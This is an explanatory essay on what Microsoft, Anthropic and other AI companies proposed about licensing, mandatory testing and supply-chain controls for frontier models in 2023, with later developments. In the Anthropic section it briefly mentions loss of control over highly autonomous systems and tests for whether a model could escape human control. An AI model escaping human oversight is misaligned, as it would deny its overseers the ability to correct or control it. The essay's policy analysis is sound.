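# What AI companies said about licensing in 2023, and whether their market positions explain it

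## What a license for AI would have meant in 2023

In 2023 the United States government began asking how to regulate the most powerful AI systems, and the companies that built them gave conflicting advice. Some wanted the government to require a license, which is a government permission that a firm must hold before it may do something. The government can attach conditions to a license and can withdraw it. American banks and airlines work under permissions of this kind, but in 2023 no federal law required a company to get permission before it built an AI model or offered one to the public, however capable the model was.

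The argument was mostly about foundation models, which are large AI models that developers train on broad data and others can adapt to many tasks. The best-known example was GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and built into its chatbot, ChatGPT. Such a model is awkward to regulate because it has no single purpose. A drug regulator knows which disease a drug is meant to treat, but nobody, including OpenAI, could have listed everything people would do with GPT-4.

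### Training, release and use

There are three points in a model's life at which a rule can apply.

In training, the first stage, the developer runs a huge quantity of text and other data through a program on thousands of specialized chips. Over weeks or months, the program adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, so that the model gets better at predicting the data. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. A rule at this stage could prevent a dangerous model from being created, or require the developer to guard the weights against theft from the first day. But before training ends, nobody has measured what the model can do. A regulator deciding this early must estimate its abilities from something else, such as the amount of computing the developer plans to use, and that may be a poor guide.

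Release is the point at which people outside the developer get access. By then the developer can test the finished model, so a rule can depend on what the model actually does. How much control the developer keeps afterwards depends on the form of release:

- A closed model is one whose weights stay with its developer. Other people use it through an app or an online interface. The developer can change the model later, cut off a customer, or switch the whole thing off.
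- An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. In 2023 most people called this "open source". NTIA, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration in the US Commerce Department, has used the longer phrase "widely available model weights". The developer can take the file off its website, but that does nothing to the copies on other people's machines.

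The last point is use, when somebody puts the model to work in a product or a decision. The same model can do both trivial and serious jobs, and a rule at this point can treat them differently. Some laws that did not mention AI already applied to use in 2023. For example, an American lender may not reject an applicant because of race or sex, whatever software it uses to decide.

An invented example helps distinguish the three points. Suppose a firm called Alder trains a very large foundation model and keeps the weights on its own servers. Two customers pay for access. One runs an app that recommends restaurants, where a mistake would probably lead to a bad dinner. The other is a bank that uses the model to decide who gets credit, where a mistake can lead to a family losing its house. A second firm, Birch, trains a model of about the same ability and posts its weights online. Thousands of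 people download them, and Birch does not know who most of them are.

In this story, Alder and Birch each train a model and release it, but only Alder can reverse its release. People then use the models in many places, and Alder has a customer relationship with only two of those places.

### Four kinds of rule

The proposals of 2023 drew on four kinds of rule. They differ in who has to act, when, and who can say no.

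| Kind of rule | Who must act | When | Who can say no |
|---|---|---|---|
| License for the developer | The firm that wants to train or release a model | Before it starts, and for as long as it holds the license | A government agency, which can refuse the license, attach conditions or withdraw it |
| Mandatory test for each model | The developer, or an outside tester with access to the model | Usually after training and before release | Whoever the law puts in charge of the result; under a weak version, nobody |
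| Rule on uses | Mainly the business that puts the model to a particular use | When the product goes into service, and while it runs | A regulator or a court, for that use only |
| Voluntary commitment | The firm that made the promise | Whenever it promised to | The firm itself |

Licenses and mandatory tests are the easiest pair to confuse, partly because a developer could face both. In civil aviation, the US regulator certifies each airline as a fit operator and separately certifies each aircraft design. An airline can lose its certificate even if all its planes are airworthy. Similarly, an AI developer could lose its license over bad security or false reporting even if its latest model had passed every test.

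A firm that needs a license may not go ahead with a model, even one that would have turned out to be harmless, until an agency has reviewed and approved its application. This lets the agency act before any damage occurs, but it needs staff who can judge applications. Every applicant also bears the cost and the wait, which a large company can usually absorb more easily than a small one.

Mandatory tests vary in strength. In a weak version, the law requires the developer to run certain tests and publish the results, but the developer may release the model whatever the results are. In a strong version, a model that fails cannot be released. The strong version is close to a license for each model, except that the developer does not need approval to be in the business. Who runs the test also matters, because a developer that designs and grades its own test can make it easier to pass.

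Under rules on uses, by contrast, a use is allowed unless the law restricts it, so lawmakers have to work out in advance which uses are risky. They can be strict about credit decisions and leave restaurant recommendations alone. But they can't easily cover a use that nobody thought of, or a danger that comes from the model being available at all, for instance to someone who doesn't intend to obey the rules.

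A voluntary commitment can contain the same promises as any of the other three, and a company that publicly breaks one may damage its reputation. But no official can use the commitment to hold back a model, even if it includes dates and details. In December 2026, for example, six companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, agreed with the White House to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. As Stan reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026), the pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

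### How the question came up in 2023

The executive branch asked first, on April 13, when NTIA published a request for comments on what it called AI accountability. The request had 34 questions, according to NTIA's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy* (2024), and its subject was wider than licensing. NTIA (2023) wanted to know which regulatory or self-regulatory measures would give outsiders reliable evidence that AI systems were legal, effective, ethical and safe. The deadline was June 12, and four days later NTIA (2023) announced that it had received roughly 1,447 written comments. Some came from AI companies, and these letters are better evidence of a company's position than remarks at a hearing, since the company had weeks to choose its words.

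On May 16, while the comment period was open, a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee heard from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI; Christina Montgomery, the chief privacy and trust officer of IBM; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University known for criticizing current AI. Altman backed licensing in fairly loose terms. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), the official record of the hearing, shows that he gave, as an example of what the government "might consider", a mix of licenses and required tests for building and releasing any model whose abilities passed a certain threshold. His example covers two of the four kinds of rule, licenses and tests, and two of the three points, building and release. He did not say in that opening statement where the threshold should lie or how to measure it. Both would affect whom the rule covered,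 which might be only a handful of firms if the threshold was high but could include university labs if it was low.

The other kinds of rule came up the same morning. Montgomery asked for rules on specific uses. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, said that AI companies should be required to test their systems, disclose known risks and give independent researchers access, and that the industry did not have to wait for Congress. Altman said OpenAI had voluntarily spent more than six months evaluating GPT-4 before release, including tests for dangerous abilities and external red teaming, in which outsiders try to make a model misbehave. A mandatory test could have included all of this, but OpenAI itself decided what to test and whether the results were good enough.

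A license also needs an agency to issue it, and there was some support for creating one. Marcus argued for a Cabinet-level organization because, he said, the risks were too many and the technology was moving too fast for existing agencies to handle separately. Pillsbury, a law firm that followed the hearing, named four senators who supported the idea of a federal AI agency: Democrats Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker, and Republican Lindsey Graham.

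Durbin could not recall large companies coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate ‘increasingly powerful’ A.I. systems* (O'Brien, 2023), a report on Altman's testimony that day, used the same verb. A company that asks for rules on its own industry invites the suspicion that it expects to gain from them. This worry is usually called regulatory capture, where regulation serves the regulated firms at the public's expense.

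On July 21 the White House announced voluntary commitments by seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. *Leading Technology Companies Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023), from the law firm Jones Day, describes the commitments as non-binding and counts eight of them, starting with internal and external security testing. *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), from the privacy advocacy group EPIC, also lists sharing information about risks and investing in cybersecurity. Microsoft and Meta both signed, although they disagreed about licensing. The commitments gave no agency the power to refuse a company anything, so signing them is little evidence of what a company thought of binding rules.

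Blumenthal had called the May hearing the first of a series, and the same subcommittee held two more hearings relevant to licensing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, testified on July 25, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, testified on September 12.

On December 5, IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance, a group that promotes open development of AI, giving one side of the disagreement over open-weight models an organization. It announced more than 50 founding members and collaborators, including Hugging Face (a company that hosts open-weight models), Intel, Oracle and several universities. Maginative's *IBM and Meta Form The AI Alliance* pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft were absent. Lazzaro's (2023) *Meta and IBM’s new AI Alliance wants to redefine the ‘open’ debate* described an industry split into camps, with advocates of openness arguing that it promotes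 innovation and provides transparency. The membership fits that description only roughly, because members as different as Intel, a chipmaker, and Cornell, a university, did not share one commercial reason to join.

Congress had still not enacted a licensing regime for AI developers by early December 2026. One of the bills before it, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before an advanced model could be released, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

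In 2023, Microsoft asked for licenses and a new regulator, Anthropic for mandatory tests and controls on the supply chain, and IBM for rules on how AI is used, while Meta and Hugging Face defended open release. Did each company ask for the rule that suited its market position, meaning what it sold, owned and depended on? A company might also have built its business around what it already believed, so would such a match be enough to show that business interest produced its advice?

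## Microsoft: licenses for the most capable models and for data centers

On May 25, 2023, nine days after Sam Altman's testimony, Microsoft published a plan for how licensing could work in its white paper *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*. Microsoft endorsed Altman's call for licenses and asked for a new government agency to issue them. It also wanted a second license, for the data centers where the models run, which Altman had not mentioned in his opening statement.

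Engineers build AI products in layers, and Microsoft's Blueprint proposes different rules for each one. The top layer consists of applications, the programs people use, such as ChatGPT or Microsoft's Bing Chat. An application sends requests to a model such as GPT-4, which runs in a data center full of specialized chips.

For applications, Microsoft mostly wanted the government to enforce existing laws. Its example was the law against discrimination in lending, which already covers banks that use AI. It said agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration would need more staff who understood AI, but in many areas would not need new laws. The main exception was AI that controls critical infrastructure, such as the electrical grid. Microsoft wanted a law requiring these systems to have "safety brakes", which are ways to disengage a system if it behaves in unintended ways.

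### The license for a model

The only models Microsoft wanted licensed were those it called highly capable, the few foundation models at or near the frontier of ability. It argued that these were different because even their developers could not fully predict them. As models grew, Microsoft wrote, they had gained some abilities that nobody foresaw and that smaller versions did not show. Even after thorough testing, the company had sometimes learned a model's limits only through a controlled release to users. Microsoft thought that American developers had held themselves to high standards so far, but that the public should not have to rely on this, particularly since other developers might be careless or hostile.

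A licensing law has to define which models it covers. The easiest measure is compute, the total calculation that goes into training. A developer can estimate it before training begins, from the number of chips and how long they will run, so a firm would know in advance whether it needed a license. Microsoft suggested that governments might start with a compute threshold, though it did not propose a number. It also acknowledged that compute is an imperfect measure of what a model can do. Better algorithms let developers get the same ability with less compute, and a new model design could change the relationship between compute and ability.

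Suppose the law requires a license for any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A firm that uses twice that amount needs a license. A year later, someone discovers a training method that is four times as efficient. The next firm can now train an equally capable model with half the threshold amount, so it needs no license. The agency could lower the threshold, but it would have to keep doing so, and a lower threshold would also cover inefficient developers whose models were not especially capable.

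Microsoft therefore wanted to replace the compute threshold "in short order" with one based on capability. The license would apply to models that were very good at things that matter for safety and security, or that showed breakthroughs people needed to understand before going further. Capability is closer than compute to the risks the law is meant to address. But Microsoft admitted that a capability threshold was more complex, since researchers would first have to settle which abilities counted. And at the start of training, a regulator would have to rely on a forecast of the model's abilities.

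For models above the threshold, Microsoft listed the requirements it had in mind. In rough order of time, they are:

1. The developer notifies the regulator before it starts a large training run.
2. It assesses the risks of the model, looking especially for dangerous abilities and for breakthroughs.
3. Experts from inside and outside the company test the model extensively before release.
4. The developer passes several checkpoints along the way. Microsoft did not describe these, but presumably somebody would look at the results so far and decide whether the work should go on.
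5. Controls on deployment depend on how risky the model seems, and on how well users, regulators and others could manage the risk that remains.
6. After release, the developer keeps monitoring the model to make sure that its guardrails work and that people still control it.

The last two steps assume a developer that can still control its model after release, which is a serious difficulty for open-weight models.

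Microsoft did not specify which test results should lead the agency to refuse a license, or who should choose the outside experts. It called its proposals early ideas and offered to help governments define the threshold and the requirements. Governments probably needed the help, since much of the expertise in 2023 was inside the companies. But accepting it would have let Microsoft help write the standard that it and its competitors would have to meet.

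### The license for a data center

An agency can't enforce a model license if it doesn't know who is training models, so Microsoft proposed licensing the operators of AI data centers too. Highly capable models needed huge amounts of computing power and specialized chips, so developers could train them in only a limited number of data centers, whose operators could notice. To get a license, an operator would have to meet standards for cybersecurity, physical security and safety architecture. It might also have to show that it complied with export controls, the rules on which technology American firms may supply to other countries.

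Microsoft borrowed part of this proposal from banking. Under "know your customer" rules, a bank must verify who its customers are, judge how risky each one is, and monitor transactions for signs of crimes such as money laundering. The government can't monitor every account, so it requires banks to do some of the monitoring. Microsoft wanted AI companies to know their cloud, their customers and their content, which it abbreviated to "KY3C".

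"Know your cloud" would have required a model's developer to use a licensed data center. "Know your customer" would have applied to whichever company dealt with the customer directly, whether the developer, an application maker or the cloud operator. Microsoft was more concerned here with sensitive uses than with every chatbot user. "Know your content" meant labeling content such as video and audio so that the public would know when AI had produced it.

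Much of the work would have fallen on cloud operators, including Microsoft. They would have to protect the models in their data centers from attack and exchange information about threats with developers and the regulator. For some sensitive uses, they would have to know who was using a model. They could help the regulator confirm that developers had the right licenses, and Microsoft suggested they might report any use of computing that looked like a large training run. They might also help enforce export controls. Where AI controlled critical infrastructure, the cloud operator would need to be able to step in if the application's safety brake failed.

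Microsoft seems to have expected the objection that licensing would send everybody to the biggest cloud providers. In discussing critical infrastructure, it wrote that a licensed operator need not be a hyperscale cloud provider, one of the few companies, such as Microsoft, that run data centers on an enormous scale. A power company, for instance, could build its own facility and qualify. Similarly, Microsoft wrote that model developers could choose among several licensed vendors, or run their own data centers if these met the standards.

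### Smith and the Blumenthal-Hawley framework

By early September 2023, Senator Blumenthal, who chaired the Judiciary subcommittee, and Josh Hawley, its senior Republican, had an outline for a law. *Sens. Richard Bluementhal (D-CT) and Josh Hawley (R-MO) Unveil Bipartisan AI Framework* (2023), a September 7 summary by the law firm Akin Gump, covers the whole outline, including liability, transparency and consumer protection.

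The text from Senator Blumenthal's office would require companies to register with an independent oversight body if they developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. To hold a license, a developer would need programs for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing data and reporting harmful incidents. The body could audit companies that applied for a license, and its staff would face strong conflict-of-interest rules. The senators included these rules to limit regulatory capture and the "revolving door", the movement of people between a regulator and the industry it regulates.

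Hawley and Blumenthal's framework was broader than Microsoft's Blueprint in one way, because even a fairly modest model could need a license if it was used for something risky. Microsoft had wanted to leave most such uses to existing law. The senators' framework did not, however, include a license for data centers, and it set no threshold for general-purpose models. *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework*, by the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that favored the framework, noted that a bill would still need specific criteria for which systems required a license.

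Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, testified on September 12, alongside a law professor and the chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia. In his written testimony, *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (Smith, 2023), he called the senators' framework "a strong and positive step" and supported its licensing regime and independent body. He again asked for licensed data centers and know-your-customer rules, which would have been additions to the senators' licensing plan. But he wrote that there were many important details to work through, including the effect on open source models.

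Smith's answers at the hearing were more specific. According to Miller's *Transcript* (2023), he asked for licenses for advanced models and also for "uses in high risk scenarios", which brought him closer to the senators' position than the Blueprint had been. He compared these licenses to driver's licenses. Senator Jon Ossoff asked whether the license would be required to train a model, sell access to it, or deploy it. Smith replied that the answer might vary, but that "mostly" it should be a license to deploy. He said a developer might also have to tell an independent authority when a training run began, and he compared the process to the safety certification of a new Boeing plane.

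This rule is weaker than the one the Blueprint seemed to describe, since Microsoft had written in May of a license "to develop or deploy" a highly capable model. If a firm needs permission only to deploy, a dangerous model can exist for months before anyone can refuse permission, and a thief could copy the weights in that time. The data-center license would have partly closed this gap, because its security standards would apply while the model was still in testing.

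Ossoff also asked about models that were not the most advanced but could still do serious harm. Smith gave the hypothetical example of an academic's open source model that does only four things well, one of which somebody could use to create a virus that spreads around the world. He said GPT-4 was relatively easy to regulate because it was expensive and few models were like it. The academic's model would need less data and fewer chips, so a compute threshold could easily miss it. Smith thought it would still need safety controls, and called this a hard problem. He also said a license should not be so hard to get that only a few big companies could have one.

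Blumenthal said at the hearing that he hoped for legislation by the end of the year. Two years later, he and Hawley introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. MacKenzie, in *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, described it as requiring developers to submit advanced systems for testing before deployment. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported that the act applied above 10^26 operations and fined developers $1 million for each day they deployed a system without taking part. The senators had chosen a compute threshold, which Microsoft had recommended only as a start.

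Smith still wanted regulation in 2026, although he described it in more general terms. In July he told Nolan (2026), in *Microsoft’s Brad Smith on Washington’s AI policy*, that frontier models needed assessment before release and that the government lacked the right tools to do this. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft president says AI faces fewer safety rules than milk*, reported in October that Smith was calling for global rules, including an emergency brake and incident reports.

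### Alder and Birch under the plan

Alder, the invented firm that keeps its weights on its own servers, would have to notify the agency before training its model. Because it runs its own servers, it would also need a data-center license, or it could move the work to an operator that had one. It would then go through the risk assessments and tests. If the agency was satisfied, Alder could sell access to the model but would have to keep monitoring it. If a serious fault appeared a month later, Alder could correct the model or switch it off, and the agency could threaten to withdraw the license if it did neither.

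Alder's two customers would have much less to do. The restaurant app would need no license. Under the Blueprint, the bank would not need one either, but fair lending laws would apply to its decisions, and Alder might have to verify the bank's identity if credit counted as a sensitive use. Under the Blumenthal-Hawley framework, the model would need a license if the oversight body considered credit a high-risk situation, however little computing went into the model.

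Birch's model is about as capable as Alder's, so Birch would need the same license. Birch could notify the agency and run the same tests, but once it posted the weights, it could not do the monitoring the license requires.

### Microsoft's business in 2023

Microsoft had a large financial interest in OpenAI. It invested $1 billion in 2019 and another $2 billion in 2021, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Strengthens OpenAI Partnership with Further Investment* (2023). It announced a third investment on January 23, 2023. DW's *Microsoft makes major investment in ChatGPT-creator OpenAI* (2023) noted that Microsoft did not disclose the amount. A figure of $10 billion was a rumor at the time, according to OnMSFT's *Microsoft extends partnership with OpenAI by making a “multibillion dollar investment”* (2023).

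The partnership also brought work to Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service, which Rappler reported would remain OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. Microsoft had built a supercomputer in Iowa for OpenAI alone, with more than 10,000 advanced graphics chips. Microsoft wrote that OpenAI had used it to develop GPT-4. Microsoft then sold other businesses access to GPT-4 through Azure and used OpenAI's models in its own products. Smith told the senators in September that more than 3,000 customers were running trials.

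Azure was a big business even without OpenAI. In July 2023 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told investors that the company's cloud revenue had passed $110 billion in the fiscal year that had just ended, and that Azure made up more than half of it for the first time.

Microsoft also did business with a developer of open-weight models, although a company in its position might be expected to want rules that favored closed models in large data centers. On July 18, 2023, between the Blueprint and Smith's testimony, Meta released its open-weight model Llama 2 and named Microsoft as its preferred partner. Azure customers could now choose Llama 2 as well as GPT-4, and Microsoft could charge for the computing in either case.

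This makes it harder to tell what Microsoft stood to gain. Azure would have lost some business if a rule had stopped companies from releasing open-weight models, but it could have gained business if the rule had instead moved those models from people's own machines into licensed data centers. Smith told Ossoff that Microsoft was trying to build a safety architecture into its data centers so that open source models could run there without causing that kind of harm, which suggests he had the second outcome in mind.

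### Whether the plan favored Microsoft

On the day the Blueprint came out, Kahn (2023), in the news report *Microsoft*, described a fear that large companies would use licensing requirements to keep out competitors. Kahn added that developers of open models were unlikely to be able to meet the know-your-customer rules, since anyone can download what they release. GeekWire pointed out that Microsoft had nearly 350 employees working on AI governance, and that few other companies could put so many people on a license application.

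Microsoft was already doing some of what it wanted the law to require. In October 2023 it told the British government that it and OpenAI had jointly defined capability thresholds, and that a model that reached one went to a joint safety board for review before release. Futurum Group's *Microsoft’s AI Safety Policies* quotes the statement. Smith wrote in September that leading cloud providers already looked for abusive customers and disabled their accounts. Parts of the license would therefore have required Microsoft to show an agency its existing procedures, while a new competitor would have had to create them.

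The Blueprint's best reply is its narrow scope. Microsoft said it wanted to regulate only the small number of models at the frontier, not the "rich ecosystem" of existing models, so a start-up with an ordinary model would not have needed a license. This would protect such start-ups as long as the threshold stayed high. It would not help firms trying to catch up with OpenAI, and those firms were Microsoft's most important commercial rivals.

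The reply about data centers is weaker. Smaller operators could apply for a license, and developers could build their own facilities if they could afford to, but most developers would still have rented from a few cloud companies. Licensing might have made this noticeably worse, depending on how much the standards cost to meet, which Microsoft did not estimate.

Microsoft also promised to help academics. It supported a National AI Research Resource, a proposed public program to give researchers computing power and data, which could have helped people outside the big companies build their own models. Its other main promise was to give more researchers access to its models and OpenAI's through Azure, which would help them study those models but wouldn't help anybody compete with them.

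The data-center license is the part of Microsoft's proposal that least fits the charge that it only wanted to burden others. Microsoft could have asked for model licenses alone. Instead it proposed that Azure should also need the government's permission to host the most advanced models, which the government could presumably revoke.

Still, the burden might have come with advantages. If a competitor of OpenAI rented computing from Azure, the plan could have required Microsoft to watch for that developer's training runs and report them. The Blueprint doesn't address this conflict of interest. Licensed cloud companies might also have found it easier to operate abroad. At the hearing, Smith described a possible export regime in which Nvidia could send chips to a country that worried the US government, provided they went to a data center run by a trusted, licensed company. Microsoft would have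 been an obvious candidate to run such a data center.

The plan would probably have been easier on Microsoft than on a new competitor, and the replies in the Blueprint reduce that advantage without removing it. This doesn't establish that Microsoft proposed the plan because of the advantage. Google also had closed models and a large cloud business, and it published its own policy paper the same month. Kahn reported that Google stopped short of asking for a new agency and wanted existing regulators to update their rules. If closed models and a cloud business were enough to make a company want a licensing agency, Google should have asked for one too.

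## Anthropic: mandatory tests and control of the supply chain

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described the dangers of AI in starker terms than Microsoft had, but he did not ask for licenses. Amodei's *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), which he gave to the Senate subcommittee on July 25, contains three recommendations:

1. Secure the AI supply chain, from the machines that make chips to the trained models on a developer's servers.
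2. Require new models to pass safety tests, both during development and before release.
3. Fund research on how to test models, with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) overseeing the process.

### The forecast behind the recommendations

Amodei sorted the risks of AI by when he expected them. Bias and false information were already problems. Loss of control over highly autonomous systems was further off, and he thought it was hard to make policy for it directly. He wanted the senators to concentrate on the period in between. Within two to three years, he wrote, AI might be good enough at science and engineering for people to use it to cause large-scale destruction, especially with biology.

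He reasoned partly from a rough measure of a system's power, which multiplied the number of chips used in training by their speed and by the efficiency of the training algorithms. By his estimates, the number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year, speed was doubling every one to two years, and efficiency was doubling about once a year. Together, the slowest of these rates give nearly sixfold growth a year, or about 32-fold in two years. The fastest give 20-fold growth a year, or 8,000-fold in three years. That range is very wide, and it describes only what goes into training, so it can't be used to predict when a model will be able to help with a weapon.

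For that, Amodei relied on Anthropic's six-month study with outside biosecurity experts. Some of the steps in causing biological harm require expertise that people can't get from Google or textbooks. The researchers found that the AI systems of 2023 could fill in some of these steps, but incompletely and unreliably. Amodei extrapolated to a "substantial risk" that systems two to three years later would fill in all of them, unless developers added safeguards.

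Amodei kept the description general and offered senators a private briefing. This was sensible given the subject, but it meant the public couldn't check how the experts had graded the answers or how quickly the answers had improved from one model to the next. The rate of improvement matters more, because the forecast depends on it. In a June 2026 essay on AI policy, he wrote that the risks were now "clearly here".

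In response to the study, Anthropic had already trained its model to refuse dangerous requests and built systems to catch users who broke its rules. Amodei argued that this wasn't enough, even if other responsible developers did the same. Someone who wanted to do harm could build a model from scratch, steal one from a company's servers, or repurpose an open-source model if a powerful enough one became available. The July commitments covered only the companies that had signed them, so he wanted a law that applied to everybody.

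### Controlling chips and models

Chips were a practical place to apply controls. Amodei told the senators that hardware had many more bottlenecks than software. The US government had already restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, so this part of his advice mostly built on existing policy.

More unusually, Amodei counted trained models as goods in the supply chain that could be "exported" through theft or uncontrolled release. To prevent theft, he wanted frontier developers, including Anthropic, to be required to meet strict cybersecurity standards. Anthropic's *AI Accountability Policy Comment* (2023), its June letter to NTIA, had recommended one such measure, under which no employee could access a model's weights without a second person's approval. "Uncontrolled release" is broader than theft. At the hearing, he used nearly the same words for publishing a large model's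 weights, so his supply-chain controls could have restricted open-weight models as well as protecting closed ones.

The supply-chain controls were also meant to make strict tests practical, since a foreign developer might overtake American companies that had to pass them. Amodei thought that keeping chips and models out of adversaries' hands would give the United States enough "breathing room" to impose such tests.

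Supply chain controls would mostly have burdened other companies. Chipmakers would have lost foreign sales, and developers in restricted countries would have lost access to hardware. Anthropic sold no chips and needed to buy many during a shortage, so fewer rival buyers abroad might have helped it. Its own expense would have been security, and it said it was already adopting the practices it recommended.

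### What a model would have to pass

Amodei prioritized tests for national security risks, such as a model helping with biological, cyber or radiological attacks. Other tests could cover bias, privacy, child safety and copyright, or measure whether an autonomous system could escape human control. Testers would examine a model at regular checkpoints during training, so that the developer could deal with a dangerous ability before it advanced further. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record of the hearing, Amodei wanted third parties and government national security experts to run some of the tests before release.

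Amodei acknowledged that good tests mostly didn't exist yet. Anthropic had told NTIA that one test of social bias, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, had occupied seven PhD students and a professor over six months. There was still no working public version that a developer could run. Tests for dangerous abilities are also hard to interpret, because a good result may only mean that the testers didn't ask the right question. Like Microsoft, Amodei said it was hard to find all of a model's bad behaviors before release, and he added that the risk comes from wide release. He warned that if nobody could measure the danger, regulation would be "a rubber stamp".

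This explains the third recommendation, and perhaps also the choice of NIST, which specializes in measurement. Since the spring, Anthropic had been asking Congress to give NIST more money. In VentureBeat's *As AI risk grows, Anthropic calls for NIST funding boost*, cofounder Jack Clark said the government could do this at once, without "anything too wild". He was still wary of elaborate schemes in January 2024, when he told Axios (2024) that Washington had sometimes tried to design perfect, intricate regulatory regimes while "starting from close to zero".

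NIST writes standards and measures things, but it generally doesn't punish companies. For example, it has long tested the accuracy of face recognition programs, which Anthropic cited as relevant experience, but a company whose program does badly can still sell it. For Amodei's tests to be binding, Congress would have had to give NIST new powers or let another agency act on its results, and he did not say which.

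Anthropic's June letter is also in tension with Amodei's demand that models pass mandatory tests. The company asked policymakers not to set static standards. It wanted auditors and developers to treat the search for a model's hidden abilities as joint research "rather than a compliance exercise", at least in the near term, but a required pass mark makes testing a compliance exercise. Congress could have started with research and added the pass mark later, but by Amodei's own forecast it had only two or three years to do both.

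### Is a mandatory pass a license?

Amodei did not use the word "license" in his written testimony or at the hearing. Senator Blumenthal had put licensing first on his list of possible rules, and the other two witnesses, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, supported it. Nobody asked Amodei directly whether he agreed, so his silence isn't evidence that he opposed licenses.

Russell and Bengio both wanted a new agency. Amodei said he was "very agnostic" about whether Congress created one or extended the powers of existing agencies, as long as it happened fast. He named 2025 and 2026 as the target years, with some chance that 2024 would already matter.

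His tests would still have given the government a power that looks a lot like licensing. He described the best case as "basically prior restraint", in which tests detect a danger and the public is never exposed to it.

Under Amodei's plan the government approves each model, whereas a developer license authorizes the company to build models. A firm that lied to officials about its security could lose its license, but under model approval alone it could still release a model that passed the tests. Model approval would also let a new group of researchers with no track record start training a large model immediately and have it tested later. Under a developer license, they would have to wait for permission, and the agency might judge them on their staff, security and finances before a model exists.

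Like the license to deploy that Smith described, product approval does not cover the period before release, when the developer could also misuse the model. Amodei's checkpoints during training and the security standards would both have reduced this problem. If developers had to stop training after a failed checkpoint, the regulator would also have had some control over development, though still one model at a time.

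Amodei compared AI models to cars and airplanes, which are useful machines that can kill people if they are badly designed. But the United States regulates cars and airplanes differently. A carmaker certifies for itself that a new car meets federal safety standards, and can sell it without the government's approval. Officials can test the car later and order a recall. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must first certify an airplane's design, and it also certifies the manufacturer.

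The rule Amodei wanted in 2023 was closer to the one for airplane designs, because a model would have to pass tests before release. He also wanted the government to have something like a car recall, a way to have models withdrawn or changed, because he expected testers to wrongly declare a model safe at least once and perhaps repeatedly. He repeated the comparison in his 2026 essay, this time naming the FAA as the kind of agency to copy.

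### Registering large training runs

Anthropic's letter to NTIA also proposed that developers be required to register large training runs confidentially with their own governments before starting them. The testimony did not include this proposal. Anthropic suggested 10^26 operations as a plausible threshold for the time being, which was probably more than any model had used by then. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI set its general reporting threshold at the same figure.

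The registration might include the size and type of the model, the total computing power, the expected completion date, a safety plan, the procedures for halting the run, and the names of the responsible staff. Microsoft also wanted developers to notify the government, but as one condition of a license. In Anthropic's version, the developer can begin once it files the information, and the government has no right to refuse. *AI Regulation*, a paper from Stanford, also treats registration, licensing and auditing as separate tools.

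The line between mandatory tests and licensing was less clear in a list of stricter measures that Anthropic thought the government "could also explore". These included a registry of who bought and used the most advanced chips, inspections of developers, and "safety verification" of large training runs. If a developer had to wait for that verification before starting, it would in effect need a license for each run.

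The letter proposed mandatory outside red teaming of advanced systems before release. It also described a risk threshold, to be set after more research. A developer could release a model below the threshold once compliance was verified. If a model exceeded the threshold and its safeguards were inadequate, the developer would have to halt deployment and notify regulators.

By June 2026 Anthropic had moved closer to proposing regulation of the producer. Its Advanced AI Framework (Anthropic, 2026) offered lawmakers several ways to block unsafe models. One was to ban a developer from deploying any more covered models until it had corrected its violations, which could include failing to publish a required report. Such a ban is similar to suspending a license. The framework raised the possibility of licensing only for the independent evaluators who test the models.

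That same month, officials ordered Anthropic to prevent foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). Anthropic took both models offline. It objected that the order hadn't come through a fair and transparent process set out in law, but repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments. The administration lifted the restrictions on June 30 (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) noted that the country still had no clear answer about who should make such a decision, or on what evidence, questions that Amodei's testimony had also largely left open three years earlier.

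### The slowdown and the open models

Amodei told the senators in writing that if the standards were as rigorous as he wanted, there was "a real possibility" of a substantial slowdown in AI development, and that the slowdown might be necessary because AI systems were hard to control even for developers that put safety first. Every developer's next model might therefore fail a strict test. He hoped that companies would instead race to be the first able to release such a model safely.

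The effect on competition would have depended on how hard the tests were. If they were demanding but passable, Anthropic would probably have gained. It specialized in safety research and had been working with an outside evaluator, the Alignment Research Center, since November 2022. It was also used to moving slowly. On the morning of the hearing, Axios (2023) described it as having taken longer than companies such as OpenAI to release products. A rule that made its rivals test for longer would have hurt them more than Anthropic. But if the tests were so hard that nobody passed, Anthropic's skill at testing would have helped it little, and OpenAI would have kept whatever lead it had in products already on sale.

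Anthropic was still raising the subject on June 4, 2026, when it called for an option to slow AI development, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*.

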